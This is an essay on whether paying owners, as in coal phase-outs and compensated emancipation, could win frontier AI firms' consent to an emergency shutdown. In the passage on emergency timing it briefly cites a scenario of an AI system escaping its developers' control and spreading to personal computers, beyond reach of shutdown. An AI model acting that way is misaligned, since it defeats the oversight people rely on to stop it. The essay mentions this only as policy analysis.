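# Compensation and buyouts as a way to overcome opposition to withdrawing a technology

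## What a buyout is and the argument for paying for an exit

A buyout is a payment to owners or rights holders for giving up an asset, a right or an activity. Governments sometimes use buyouts to withdraw a technology, which means ending its existing use by closure, ban or shutdown. The owners of the plants, boats or patents stand to lose from a withdrawal and can often prevent it. Governments have paid power companies to close coal plants, fishermen to retire boats, tobacco growers to give up their quotas and, in the nineteenth century, slaveholders to free the people they held.

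Some researchers and legislators now want governments to be able to halt or shut down frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms and chips that produce them. Those firms have money and political influence. Could a promise of compensation persuade them to accept a shutdown in an emergency?

Canada's buyout of wine growers, described in *Buy-in for Buyouts* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2023), is a small example of a buyout that went well. After the 1988 free trade agreement with the United States, Canada had to remove protection for its wine growers. The government offered them $8,100 an acre to pull out low-quality vines, and over 70% of vineyards in British Columbia accepted. The acreage devoted to wine fell from 3,456 in 1988 to 1,047 a year later. The offer was voluntary, and most growers who refused it made wine good enough to survive without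 protection.

### Payments that resemble a buyout

Compensation is any payment for a loss caused by withdrawing a technology, whether the payment is legally required or politically necessary. Where the law requires compensation, the owner's consent does not matter. Under US takings law, for instance, the government can acquire property against the owner's will but owes just compensation. A buyout is compensation paid in exchange for the owner's consent. The likely court award still affects the price of a buyout, because an owner who expects to win in court will not sell for much less.

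Transition aid goes to workers and regions. When the Canadian province of Alberta decided to end coal power, it set up a fund to top up laid-off workers' income to 75% of their previous earnings and separately agreed to pay the owners of power plants. Arel-Bundock and Pelc call both kinds of payment buyouts, but the difference matters because workers don't decide whether a plant closes. Aid to workers may calm a region's opposition, but the owner still has to agree to the closure or lose a fight over it.

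A bailout keeps a failing firm running, while a buyout pays a firm, often a healthy one, to stop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring against AI disasters, argues that governments cannot credibly refuse to bail out a firm that is critical to the wider economy, and asks whether the frontier AI industry has become that critical. A company that expects a bailout after a disaster has less reason to accept a buyout beforehand.

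A buyout differs from a bribe, which pays someone who acts on behalf of others to breach their duty, usually in secret. A buyout is public, and the owner gives up something that was lawful to own or do. Voters do not always see much difference. Arel-Bundock and Pelc ran survey experiments on buying out the US coal and tax-preparation industries and found that the main objection was moral. Respondents disliked rewarding groups that had held up a useful reform, and this mattered more to them than bad incentives, which economists tend to raise first.

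Governments can also soften a loss without paying anyone. Masur and Nash, writing on legal transitions, discuss monetary compensation alongside grandfathering, which lets existing users carry on under the old rules. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, adds delayed and partial implementation. Coal closures relied heavily on delay. Alberta agreed to pay the owners of six plants a total of 97 million Canadian dollars a year for 14 years, and the plants could burn coal until 2030.

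### Why a few losers can stop a change that helps many

Suppose that closing an industry would leave ten million people $10 better off each and cost three owners $10 million each. The public would gain $100 million and the owners would lose $30 million. Hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $10, but each owner has reason to spend up to $10 million on lawyers, lobbyists and campaigns to keep the industry open.

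Real cases can be just as lopsided. Arel-Bundock and Pelc cite estimates that automatic tax filing would save Americans and their government about $2 billion a year in time and processing. The tax-preparation industry spends over $30 million a year lobbying to block it, about one and a half cents for each dollar of public gain. When Arel-Bundock and Pelc wrote, the lobbying had succeeded.

This account can be overstated. Trebilcock, a professor of law and economics at Toronto, points out that since the 1980s many countries have privatized state firms, deregulated industries and expanded environmental and safety rules, often over the opposition of concentrated interests. In an extract from his book *Dealing with Losers*, published in *Policy Options* (2014), he still treats easing the costs of reform for specific groups as central, but he also stresses leadership and appeals to citizens' values.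 A government with enough support may therefore not need to buy anyone out.

The economic argument for paying dates from 1939, when Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what is now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts Kaldor's example, the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, which harmed landowners and helped everyone who bought bread.

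The invented industry above passes, because 100 is more than 30. If the public pays the owners an amount P, the public gains 100 − P and the owners gain P − 30, so both sides are better off at any price between 30 and 100. At a price of 50, for example, the public gains 50 and the owners gain 20. The total gain is 70 whatever the price, and the two sides bargain only over how to split it.

The test requires only that compensation be possible, so a change can pass without anyone paying it. Kaldor thought the decision to pay was a political matter on which an economist had little to say. If the losers are paid and nobody ends up worse off, the result is a Pareto improvement. Feldman notes that such a reform would win unanimous support, which is the political attraction of a buyout. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, complained that reformers had usually failed to compensate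 losers, leaving "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He did not think every loser should get money, since some may not deserve it and others took a risk they could have foreseen. A 1980 article in the magazine *Regulation* gives another reason to pay: agencies that must compensate losers may estimate the costs of their policies more realistically.

Hicks measured the loss from closing a firm as the compensation its customers would need for doing without the product, plus whatever its producers earned above the next-best use of the same resources. In the example, the customers' loss therefore has to come out of the 100 before it is compared with the owners' 30, and that 30 is smaller than the owners' revenue. Hicks also insisted on counting any damage that the compensation itself does to production. If each dollar raised in taxes costs the public $1.20, the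 highest acceptable price drops from 100 to about 83.

The economist Tibor Scitovsky found a deeper flaw in 1941. When a change leaves society with more of one good and less of another, the test can approve both the change and its reversal. Feldman explains that money gains and losses add up consistently if relative prices stay the same. That is a fair assumption for a few thousand acres of vines, but a much weaker one for a technology used across a whole economy.

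### Three scopes of AI withdrawal

"Shutting down AI" can mean several things, and the owners' loss depends on which.

In a training halt, nobody trains new frontier models, but people go on using the ones that exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty along these lines from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), roughly a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. In effect, companies could keep selling their existing products but would lose the ones they hoped to build.

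A service shutdown also takes existing models out of service. Companies lose their current revenue, and their customers lose a tool they may have organized their work around. A shutdown is also much harder to enforce. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

In a hardware shutdown, the owners of AI chips switch them off as well. Barnett treats this as a last resort for cases where rival states do not trust any method of monitoring what the chips are doing and want inspectors to see that they are powered off. A shutdown ends the economic benefit of running even harmless models and extends the loss to data center owners.

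US lawmakers have begun to consider emergency powers of this kind but have not settled their scope. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) objects that it remains unclear who would activate the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

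### Why an emergency leaves so little time

Coal does its damage gradually. A plant that closes a year late adds a year's pollution, which is harmful but limited, so governments could offer owners more time before closure as part of the compensation.

An AI emergency may not leave years to arrange a buyout. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives two examples of such emergencies: an AI system escaping its developers' control, and a criminal using AI for a large cyberattack. The paper considers it fairly straightforward to shut down a system that is still confined to data centers, but doubts that anyone could shut it down once it has spread to personal computers. It also describes a "Last-minute Wake-up" scenario, in which world leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already caused serious harm. Barnett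 adds that there are no clear points of no return to warn governments how long they have left. This evidence doesn't establish an exact deadline, but software can copy itself between machines far faster than lawyers can value a company, so it seems more sensible to plan for days or weeks than for years.

Long negotiations then reduce the public gain that the buyout is meant to secure. Suppose that gain starts at 100 and shrinks by 10 with every week of negotiation, while the owners' loss stays at 30. By the seventh week the gain has fallen to 30, and no price leaves both sides better off. Grandfathering and delay are of little use in such a case if the existing models are themselves the danger, so the buyer has to rely almost entirely on cash, or the promise of it, to persuade the owners.

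### The six premises

The argument for a buyout of frontier AI in an emergency depends on six claims, which the following sections test in turn.

1. Resistance comes from people whose loss money can make good. An investor's loss is mostly financial. Other losses are harder to price: *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (2025) reports that schemes which pay people to give up their work often meet with protests, even where they would raise total welfare. AI executives may be a hard case too. Barnett expects the heads of AI companies to be people who believe strongly in the benefits of building advanced AI, and a believer may turn down a price that a shareholder would take.

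2. Someone can set a price, or postpone setting it, in the time available. Even for coal, an old industry with long accounts, the estimates vary widely. One published in 2014 put the cost of buying out the US industry at $50 billion, without miners' pensions. Arel-Bundock and Pelc, scaling up from Alberta's deal, arrived at about $80 billion for the power plants and the railways that serve them. The alternative is for the government to act first and settle the bill afterwards.

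3. Expecting payment does not enlarge what the government must buy. This is the problem of moral hazard, riskier behavior by people who expect someone else to bear the loss. Arel-Bundock and Pelc give the example of patents. If governments regularly bought them out, speculators would acquire more patents in order to sell them to the state. For AI the equivalent would be companies that build more data centers, or build them sooner, because they expect the government to cover the loss.

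4. The exit lasts. Growers who have pulled out their vines would need years to grow new ones. A company that has agreed to delete a model may still have a copy, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Promises on the government's side can fail as well, because once the owners have closed down, it gains by not paying them. Economists call this a commitment problem.

5. Someone can afford it. A buyout costs a lot at the start and saves money later, which is awkward for legislators. In 1985 two US senators proposed to replace farm price supports with temporary payments. Budget officials put the cost at $51 billion over three years, and Republicans rejected the plan as too expensive. The old program then cost $25.8 billion in its first year alone. The sums for frontier AI would be larger, and a disaster that does not happen produces no revenue with which to repay the borrowing.

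6. The people paid are those who control the technology. The Canadian growers owned their vines, and an agreement with them settled the matter. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a different situation in AI, where each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raise the same difficulty in another form, since the developer that would receive the payment no longer decides who uses them.

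## Whether payment reduces opposition: evidence from coal regions

The first premise is that money can make up for the losses of the people who resist. The best evidence on this comes from coal, because dozens of governments have set a date for ending coal power and many have promised money to those who will lose by it. Mine and plant owners, their workers, and voters in coal regions can all resist, and a payment that satisfies one group may do nothing for the others.

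### What governments have promised

For *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (2024), Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues compiled a database of these promises. They listed every country that had coal plants and an official, dated pledge to close them. They then searched laws, budgets and government websites for public money intended for the workers, companies, regions or countries affected. In two surveys and three workshops, they asked experts what the search had missed. They left out private investment.

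The study found 43 countries with a dated pledge to exit coal and 24 with a compensation policy. Of those 24, only South Africa had no exit date. Compensation could be estimated for 21 countries and totaled $209 billion, with a range of $163 billion to $258 billion. Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam, Poland and South Korea account for about $191 billion of the total.

Governments had planned these sums but not necessarily paid them. The least certain part is $107 billion for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa under Just Energy Transition Partnerships, in which richer countries promise to help finance a move away from coal. The donors had committed only $25 billion of this. The other $82 billion, about 40% of the worldwide total, is a projection of what the partnerships would cost if they continued until the coal plants closed.

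To compare countries, Nacke and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide each pledge would avoid. This was the difference between emissions if plants retire at the usual age for their country and emissions if they close by the pledged date. Compensation averaged $37.5 per ton avoided (range $29 to $46), within the range of European Union carbon prices over the preceding five years. Governments that planned to close larger or younger fleets early generally promised more. In regressions covering 39 countries, avoided emissions were a more consistent predictor of the amount of compensation than the size of the coal sector, national wealth or access to foreign funding.

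Most of the money does not go to the people who lose their jobs. The partnerships do not specify how recipients will divide their funds, but Nacke and colleagues traced the rest of the money. Regional authorities receive $66 billion (65%) for economic development, mining and power companies in six countries receive $23 billion (23%), and $6 billion (6%) goes to unemployment benefits and retraining. Workers' share is probably somewhat higher than 6%, since regions may spend some of their money on retraining.

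Compensation ranges from 0.001% to 0.6% of a country's GDP a year when spread over the years between pledge and exit. The part that countries fund themselves never exceeds 0.1%. Nacke and colleagues suggest that there may be a ceiling on what national budgets can fund, which would matter a great deal for a buyout as large as one of frontier AI. But 0.1% isn't necessarily the most that countries could pay. Coal is a small part of many of these economies, and governments may not have needed to spend more.

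China and India, which have the largest coal fleets, have not pledged to give up coal. Compensating them at the average rate per ton for an exit fast enough to keep warming to 2°C would cost about $2.4 trillion, more than eleven times the worldwide total for compensation so far.

### Why the correlation is not proof

Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge had a compensation policy. We would expect this if compensation were necessary, as the paper's title asserts, but also if governments that want to leave coal are more willing to pay. A government whose voters care about the climate might set an early date and find the money easily, even if the money changed no opponent's mind. The regressions control for wealth and the state's administrative capacity, but these are poor proxies for political will.

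The choice of countries is another problem. Nacke and colleagues began mainly with countries that had already made a pledge, so their database has little information about governments that gave up because they could not afford to pay, or that offered money and were refused. Testing whether payment makes an exit possible would require comparing governments that offered money with similar governments that did not, and seeing which closed their plants.

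Some countries do not fit the pattern. Twenty, including the United Kingdom, pledged to give up coal without any compensation policy, though their fleets were smaller. South Africa set no exit date even after donors promised it $9 billion. Nacke's thesis, *The cost of phasing out coal* (2023), describes a dispute that its data cannot settle. Some researchers and officials consider compensation crucial, while critics think it burdens taxpayers to support coal companies and may even prolong coal use.

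### Buying the consent of companies and workers

Spain's Just Transition Agreement is a useful case because researchers interviewed the people who negotiated it. A Socialist government took office in June 2018 and proposed a deal to the mining companies, the unions and the provincial governments. After six weeks of talks, they agreed to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019, with €250 million in support for the affected municipalities through 2027. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023) report in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* that miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year worked, and access to retraining.

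The package came to roughly €149,000 for each of the estimated 1,677 miners and subcontractors who stood to lose their jobs, although much of it was for new businesses and environmental restoration in mining towns. Union and business negotiators both said they would have preferred a later closing date, but named the protection for workers and the investment in local industry as reasons for accepting.

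The mining companies had little bargaining power. Their mines depended on state subsidies, and a 2010 EU decision made that aid conditional on closing uncompetitive mines by the end of 2018, so the companies might have faced closure even if they had refused the deal. Bolet and colleagues conclude that such agreements are easier to reach when an industry is already weak. Frontier AI companies are in a much stronger position, since a company that refuses a buyout may keep a fast-growing business. The Spanish deal is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would accept a buyout.

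Some governments can close a plant without its owner's consent. In the Netherlands, courts rejected compensation requests from the owners of two coal plants. Germany negotiated payments with its main lignite companies, RWE and LEAG, but this alone doesn't show that the closures would have failed without payment.

*Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* (2026), a review of coal regions, reports that early retirement is the most widely used labor-market measure in European coal transitions. It also concludes that income support alone calms a region in the short run but leaves its economy underperforming for years afterwards. That outcome might be acceptable if the only aim is to get through the closure.

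Even generous national packages may leave workers worse off. Germany has promised more compensation than any other country in Nacke and colleagues' database. Triantafyllou (2026), in *Earnings lost in the green transition*, used German employment records to compare workers in coal mining and electricity generation with workers in other industries, before and after Germany's coal exit law. The study also compared districts that depended heavily on coal power with districts that did not. Affected workers' annual earnings from work fell by 8.6% and their days in employment by 5.4%, almost entirely because of losses among electricity workers. Their total income may have fallen less, because earnings from work probably leave out some compensation, such as early-retirement payments.

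### Whether voters reward the deal

Spain held a national election in April 2019, six months after the agreement. Bolet and colleagues used it to test whether the deal had reduced the Socialist vote in mining areas. They compared 108 municipalities covered by the agreement with 416 others in the same three provinces, using results from the elections of 2008, 2011, 2015, 2016 and 2019. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the Socialist vote in the other municipalities from the change in the mining ones. This removes any national swing that affected both groups equally. It depends on the two groups having followed the same trend beforehand, and their Socialist vote had moved in parallel until 2016.

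The Socialist share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.1 points, so the effect was probably positive but could have been small. The gain is still striking for a party that had just agreed to close the main local industry. An earlier study of Spanish towns found that governing parties lost 1.6 points where a company moved production abroad. If the Socialists would have lost a similar share by closing the mines without a deal, the agreement helped them by more than 1.8 points.

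It is harder to say how much of this was due to the money. Bolet and colleagues found no sign that the Socialists gained more where miners made up a larger share of the population, as would be expected if miners had voted Socialist because of their own payments. They think the unions persuaded the wider community by holding local assemblies to explain the deal and endorsing the Socialists before the election. The gain was indeed larger in Asturias, where more miners belonged to unions, but this compares only one province with two others, and Asturias may have differed in other ways.

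Germany compensated the affected groups and involved unions and companies in the decisions, much as Spain did, but its voters reacted differently. Stutzmann (2025), in *Asymmetric backlash against structural economic change*, studied closures of coal plants and mines between 2007 and 2022. In municipalities where a plant or mine closed, the Social Democrats lost vote share and more people abstained. Stutzmann attributes this to a sense of economic loss and to disappointment with the party that voters associated with the issue.

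Timing may explain some of the difference. Spaniards voted eight months before the deadline for closing the mines, when the agreement was still mostly a promise. Stutzmann measured what happened after closures. If timing does matter, a promise of compensation can win support at first and lose it later, when people see what has become of their town. For an emergency withdrawal, early support might be enough, provided a later government could not easily reverse the decision.

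Votes are also an imperfect measure of whether people accept a closure. Lusatia, a lignite region in eastern Germany, is a stronghold of the far-right AfD, which won more than a third of the vote in some towns, according to ProPublica's *What Germany’s Effort to Leave Coal Behind Can Teach the U.S*. The government had committed billions of euros to companies, workers and the region, but Lusatia's towns had been losing people for decades, so voters had other grievances too. In The Local's *Proud of our tradition* (2024), the mayor of Spremberg, a Lusatian town, says that most residents have grudgingly accepted the coal exit. Some of those residents may well vote for the AfD.

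The United States shows how voters can react without a national compensation plan like Germany's. *Backlash to fossil fuel phase-outs* (2022) compared counties that lost coal-mining jobs with similar or neighboring counties. The job losses raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about 4 points in 2012 and 3.2 points in 2016. The shift in votes was about three times the number of jobs lost, so many people who had never been miners must have changed their vote. The paper reports the effect only in poorer places where coal had provided a large share of the jobs. The United States and Spain differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that compensation caused Spain's better result.

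How governments spend the money also seems to matter. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Can Regional Policy Stabilize Structural Transformation* examines regional aid in Germany, though not coal aid specifically. Infrastructure spending was associated with a lower AfD vote, while aid to businesses had no statistically significant effect. The data cover three western states, according to the researchers' Social Europe article *Targeted Infrastructure Spending Slows AfD Gains In Germany’s Industrial Heartlands*, so the result may not apply to Lusatia.

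### What people in coal regions want

Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022), in *Creating Climate Coalitions*, surveyed national samples in the United States and India and separate samples of people in coal regions, including 516 Americans and 1,556 Indians. They described a policy that would raise energy bills and put fossil fuel workers out of work. Respondents then divided the policy's revenue among payments to those workers, protection against climate damage, green energy and an equal rebate for everyone.

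Americans in coal regions gave 35% to the workers, compared with 22% in the national sample. Indians in coal regions gave 32%, compared with 26%. So the wider public was willing to give displaced workers a fair amount, whereas Arel-Bundock and Pelc found a moral objection to paying off whole industries. This may be because voters are more generous to workers than to companies.

This exercise measures how people would spend the money once a policy exists, but does not show that the money would make them accept the policy. Gaikwad and colleagues came closer to testing that by reanalyzing an earlier survey experiment, in which other researchers had varied the contents of a climate plan. Adding money to retrain fossil fuel workers raised support in the main coal states of West Virginia, Wyoming and Kentucky, and also in Louisiana and Alaska, but not in Texas. Respondents in all these states,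 however, were judging a hypothetical plan that no company or union was campaigning against.

Many people in coal regions also want to protect something besides their income. Among fossil fuel workers in the American coal sample, 52% preferred payments to whole communities over payments to individuals who lost their jobs, compared with 37% of fossil fuel workers in the national sample. In the full coal sample, 72% agreed that governments should avoid policies that harm coal jobs because such policies threaten the identity of coal workers and their communities, compared with 57% in the national sample. The question combines concern about identity with opposition to the policy itself, so the gap between the samples is more informative than either figure. It suggests that some of the loss is hard to compensate with money.

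*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) casts further doubt on whether payment reduces opposition. It studies the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which gave extra tax credits to renewable energy projects in certain US areas that depended on fossil fuels, and compares these areas with others that had similar fossil fuel employment but did not qualify. Support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points more in the areas with extra credits, but support for new limits on carbon emissions did not change significantly. The credits subsidized new projects and did not require any plant to close, so this is only indirect evidence about buyouts. Still, residents became more supportive of the industry that brought money to their area without becoming more willing to restrict the old one, and a withdrawal needs them to accept that restriction.

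## Compensated emancipation in Britain and Washington DC

Spain's mining companies were already weak when they agreed to close. Many nineteenth-century slaveholders were rich and well connected, so abolition is a harder test of what owners will accept. In 1833 Britain paid slaveholders in most of its empire, and in 1862 the United States paid those in Washington, DC. Slaveholders in Delaware and other border states rejected similar offers.

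Slavery was a crime against the people held in it, and neither coal mining nor AI development is comparable in that respect. The evidence on how payment works and how much money a state can raise still applies to both. In each of these cases, any compensation was for the slaveholders, although the enslaved people were the injured party.

### Britain's £20 million

Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act on 28 August 1833. It freed more than 800,000 people, who received nothing, and set aside £20 million for their owners. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes this package as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition.

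The sum was about 40% of annual government spending, according to History Workshop's *The Legacies of British Slave-Ownership* (2014). That figure can mislead because the British state was then very small. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin, 1973) puts the payment at about one-twentieth of national product. A modern state that spends 40% of national income could cover the same share of national income with an eighth of its annual budget.

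The planters' main lobby, the Society of West India Planters and Merchants, was resigned to the end of slavery by the mid-1820s and concentrated on how much owners would be paid. In 1823 it resolved that an enslaved person's right to freedom could not affect "the Title of Master to Compensation". Owners argued that they had invested in good faith in a lawful business, and that widows, children and lenders depended on it.

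Slave ownership was widespread. The Legacies of British Slavery project at University College London has put the records of about 46,000 claimants online. Roughly 40% were women, and about half the money went to people living in Britain. Dorothy Little, a 70-year-old widow in Bristol, received £297 for 13 enslaved people in Jamaica. If Parliament had refused to pay, it would have angered respectable families at home as well as planters overseas.

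The government raised £15 million through a public loan from a group of financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore. It raised the other £5 million by issuing more of an existing government stock. Anson and Bennett note that Britain had never before added so much to its debt in peacetime. Owners who received stock mostly wanted cash. By 1844, recipients and their agents had sold almost all the £3.4 million in stock that Anson and Bennett traced.

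In 2015, Britain finished repaying the money it had borrowed for compensation. Repayment took 180 years because of the terms of the borrowing, so the delay is weak evidence of what Britain could afford. HM Treasury (2018) explained that the government had rolled the loan into other bonds and finally into one with no fixed repayment date. The government could redeem that bond at any time from 1957 but never had to. It did so on 1 February 2015, when it was clearing all its remaining undated bonds.

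### How the commissioners valued claims

Parliament fixed the total first and left a commission to divide it. The formula appears in the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*. For each of 19 colonies, the commissioners multiplied the number of enslaved people by their average sale price over the eight years to the end of 1830. They then shared out the fund in proportion:

colony's share = £20 million × (colony's people × average price) ÷ (the same product summed over all colonies)

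The period used to set prices ended more than two years before the Act passed, so owners could not raise their awards by trading at inflated prices once a payment looked certain. The commissioners also had to ignore any sale with conditions that affected the price. Within each colony, they sorted enslaved people into classes and gave each class an average value. The Act also required them to consider the claims of lenders and heirs (Irish Statute Book).

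The commissioners valued an enslaved person at an average of about £69 14s in Mauritius, where plantations were newer and more productive, and £31 16s in the Virgin Islands. Anson and Bennett's figures also show that the fund fell well short of these valuations. At £69 14s each, the 68,613 people enslaved in Mauritius had an assessed value of about £4.8 million, but slave owners there received £2.1 million, or 44%. The same calculation gives 44% for the Cape of Good Hope. If that rate applied everywhere, as the formula implies, the assessed value across the empire was about £45 million.

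So in cash, British owners accepted less than half of the market price, and they had to wait for it. Slavery legally ended on 1 August 1834, and the first payments came a year later. Under another section of the Irish Statute Book text, nobody in a colony could collect until the Crown had declared that the colony's legislature had passed adequate laws to carry out abolition. Barbados and the Virgin Islands were slow to ratify the Act, and owners there waited longer.

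Disputes over who should receive an award did not delay abolition either. The commission sent contested claims to a separate account at the Bank of England, and the last payments from it came in 1844, ten years after slavery had legally ended. Parliament had capped the total, so it could leave almost all valuation questions until later.

### The second payment, in labor

The Act also gave owners unpaid labor. It made every enslaved person over the age of six an "apprenticed labourer", who had to keep working for their former owner without pay for up to six years. The historian Hilary Beckles values this labor at £27 million, according to the law firm Leigh Day's *Unequal*. By that estimate, it was worth more than the £20 million the British government paid in cash. The cash and labor together come to £47 million, close to the £45 million at which the commissioners valued everyone enslaved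 in the empire. Owners may therefore have accepted 44% in cash because Parliament let them take the rest in unpaid labor from the people it was freeing.

The apprentices' labor was a less secure form of compensation than the cash. After protests in Trinidad and elsewhere, full emancipation came on 1 August 1838, two years before field workers were due to finish their apprenticeships. A government can cut short a benefit spread over several years, which gives owners one reason to insist on money at the start.

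Some northern US states had already compensated owners only by delaying freedom. New York's law of 1799 required the children of enslaved mothers to work for their mother's owner until the age of 25 for women and 28 for men. This cost taxpayers nothing and gave owners time to evade the law. New York's enslaved population fell from 20,343 in 1800 to 10,088 in 1820, when natural growth should have raised it. Goldin calculates that some 19,200 people were missing from the count because owners had freed them, abandoned them as children or smuggled them to slave states. One historian she cites believes that smuggling was the main explanation.

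### Washington, 1862

On 16 April 1862, a year into the Civil War, Congress ended slavery in the District of Columbia. Only owners loyal to the Union qualified for compensation, according to the National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act*. Commissioners valued each person individually, but their awards could not exceed an average of $300 per person. They approved more than 930 petitions and granted freedom to 2,989 people, according to the U.S. Senate.

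Each award depended on the appraisal, so owners wrote their petitions like advertisements. Civil War Washington's *Mining the Compensated Emancipation Petitions* describes one from Charles Homiller, a butcher who claimed payment for a dozen people. One was Mary Ann Hawkins, aged 26, whom he had bought when she was three or four. He praised her as a "good, thorough house servant".

Congress offered the people freed in Washington money only if they left the country. It set aside $100,000 for emigration, with up to $100 for each person.

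Goldin estimates that $300 was slightly less than half of the 1860 price in the area. She says Washington's owners readily sold at that price, probably because they feared that a victorious South would seize their property. But "sold" overstates their choice, because Congress had ended slavery in the District at once and owners could only apply for partial payment or go without. Their petitions show that they preferred $300 to nothing, not that they would have agreed to abolition at that price.

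### The offers that owners refused

Abraham Lincoln wanted the slave states that had stayed in the Union to give up slavery voluntarily, with federal money to help compensate slaveholders. He began in the fall of 1861 with Delaware, where fewer than 2,000 people were enslaved. He drafted one bill for gradual emancipation and another for the federal government to share the cost of compensation. According to the website Mr. Lincoln and Freedom, opposition in the state was so strong that his allies never introduced the bills.

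Compensated emancipation in the border states and the District of Columbia would have cost far less than the war. Swanson's *What Slavery Cost* quotes a letter in which Lincoln calculated that freeing all 1,798 enslaved people in Delaware at $400 each would cost $719,200. The war was costing $2 million a day. He also calculated that the cost of less than 87 days of war would pay to free everyone enslaved in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District.

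In March 1862 Lincoln asked Congress to promise financial help to any state that adopted gradual abolition. Congress passed the resolution, but no state came forward. On 12 July he called the border-state members to the White House and told them that the war would already have been "substantially ended" if they had all voted for the resolution (Freedmen and Southern Society Project, *The President to Congressional Representatives from the Border States*). He also warned them that the war would wear slavery away in their states and leave them with nothing in exchange. Ball (2013) records that they rejected his plan by twenty to eight.

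In the majority's reply, *Border State Congressmen to Abraham Lincoln*, Calvert, Menzies and 18 other signatories set out the slave owners' case. They complained first that the plan was "a radical change of our social system" that Congress had rushed through. They called $300 per enslaved person far below the real value, but also said the country could not afford it. For the six states they listed, compensation would cost $359 million, or $478 million including the cost of sending the freed people abroad. They saw no reason for loyal states to make a sacrifice that the federal government had not asked of others.

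The congressmen also doubted that the money would ever arrive. While the Senate was debating the March resolution, a Kentucky senator had proposed appropriating $500,000 for it, and the Senate had rejected the proposal. "We cannot trust any thing to the contingencies of future legislation," the congressmen wrote. They said their states would consider the offer carefully if Congress first put enough money at the president's disposal.

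This is a case of the commitment problem. A state that abolished slavery would have given up its bargaining power and then depended on later Congresses to pay. Lincoln seems to have understood this. On the day of the reply, he sent Congress a draft bill, printed in *Message from President Lincoln*, that would have required the president to deliver bonds to any state once it had abolished slavery. Congress never enacted the bill or any later version of it.

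The congressmen may have stressed the lack of funding because it was a more respectable objection than wanting to keep slavery. Delaware gives some support to that suspicion, since the plan failed there even though the cost was tiny and the owners were few. The refusal turned out badly for the owners, because slavery ended throughout the country by December 1865 and the Fourteenth Amendment later voided all claims for the loss of enslaved people.

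### Why a buyout cheaper than the war did not happen

Goldin estimates that buying the freedom of everyone enslaved in the United States in 1860 would have cost $2.7 billion. She started from sale prices in New Orleans and adjusted them for age and sex. An earlier estimate, based on higher prices, was about $1 billion more.

Under her plan, the government would have given owners 30-year bonds at 6% interest. Repaying them would have taken about $195 million a year, or $7.25 for each white resident. That was about 5% of average income ($141) in the first year. Freeing children only when they grew up would have cost taxpayers much less by shifting the burden to those children.

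The war cost far more. The economic historian Roger Ransom reports a later estimate by Goldin and Frank Lewis of $6.6 billion in direct costs, divided almost equally between North and South, including military spending, destroyed property and the economic value of the lives lost. The buyout easily passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Even if the North had paid the entire $2.7 billion itself, it would have saved about $3.4 billion in direct costs, while the South would have received the money and avoided its own share of the war's costs.

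But this compares the buyout with a war whose length nobody knew in advance. Many people in 1861 expected the fighting to last a few months, according to a question-and-answer column in the newspaper Creative Loafing. At Lincoln's figure of $2 million a day, a three-month war would have cost the Union $180 million, one-fifteenth of the price of the buyout. Before secession, Northern taxpayers could have spent even less by leaving slavery alone, and the people slavery harmed most had no vote.

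The cost was also much larger relative to national product in the United States than in Britain. A full-price buyout would have taken 64% of the US national product of about $4.2 billion, compared with 5% in Britain. Even at Britain's rate of 44% of assessed value, it would have taken 28%. Ransom adds that annual federal spending would have tripled even with payments spread over 25 years, and that opponents of slavery were unwilling to pay so much.

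Slaveholders had little reason to sell. The value of the people they held had risen from about $300 million in 1805 to nearly $3 billion in 1860, and slavery supplied about 31% of white people's income in the seven main cotton states. Market prices may also have understated what planters stood to lose. Goldin's calculation assumes that freed people would keep working as laborers, so planters could hire them without wages rising. But after the war, freed families withdrew up to a third of their labor, for instance by working shorter hours than owners had forced on them.

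Goldin explicitly leaves bargaining out of her calculation. If both sides had known what the war would cost, Southern leaders could have held out on behalf of the whole region for much more than $2.7 billion.

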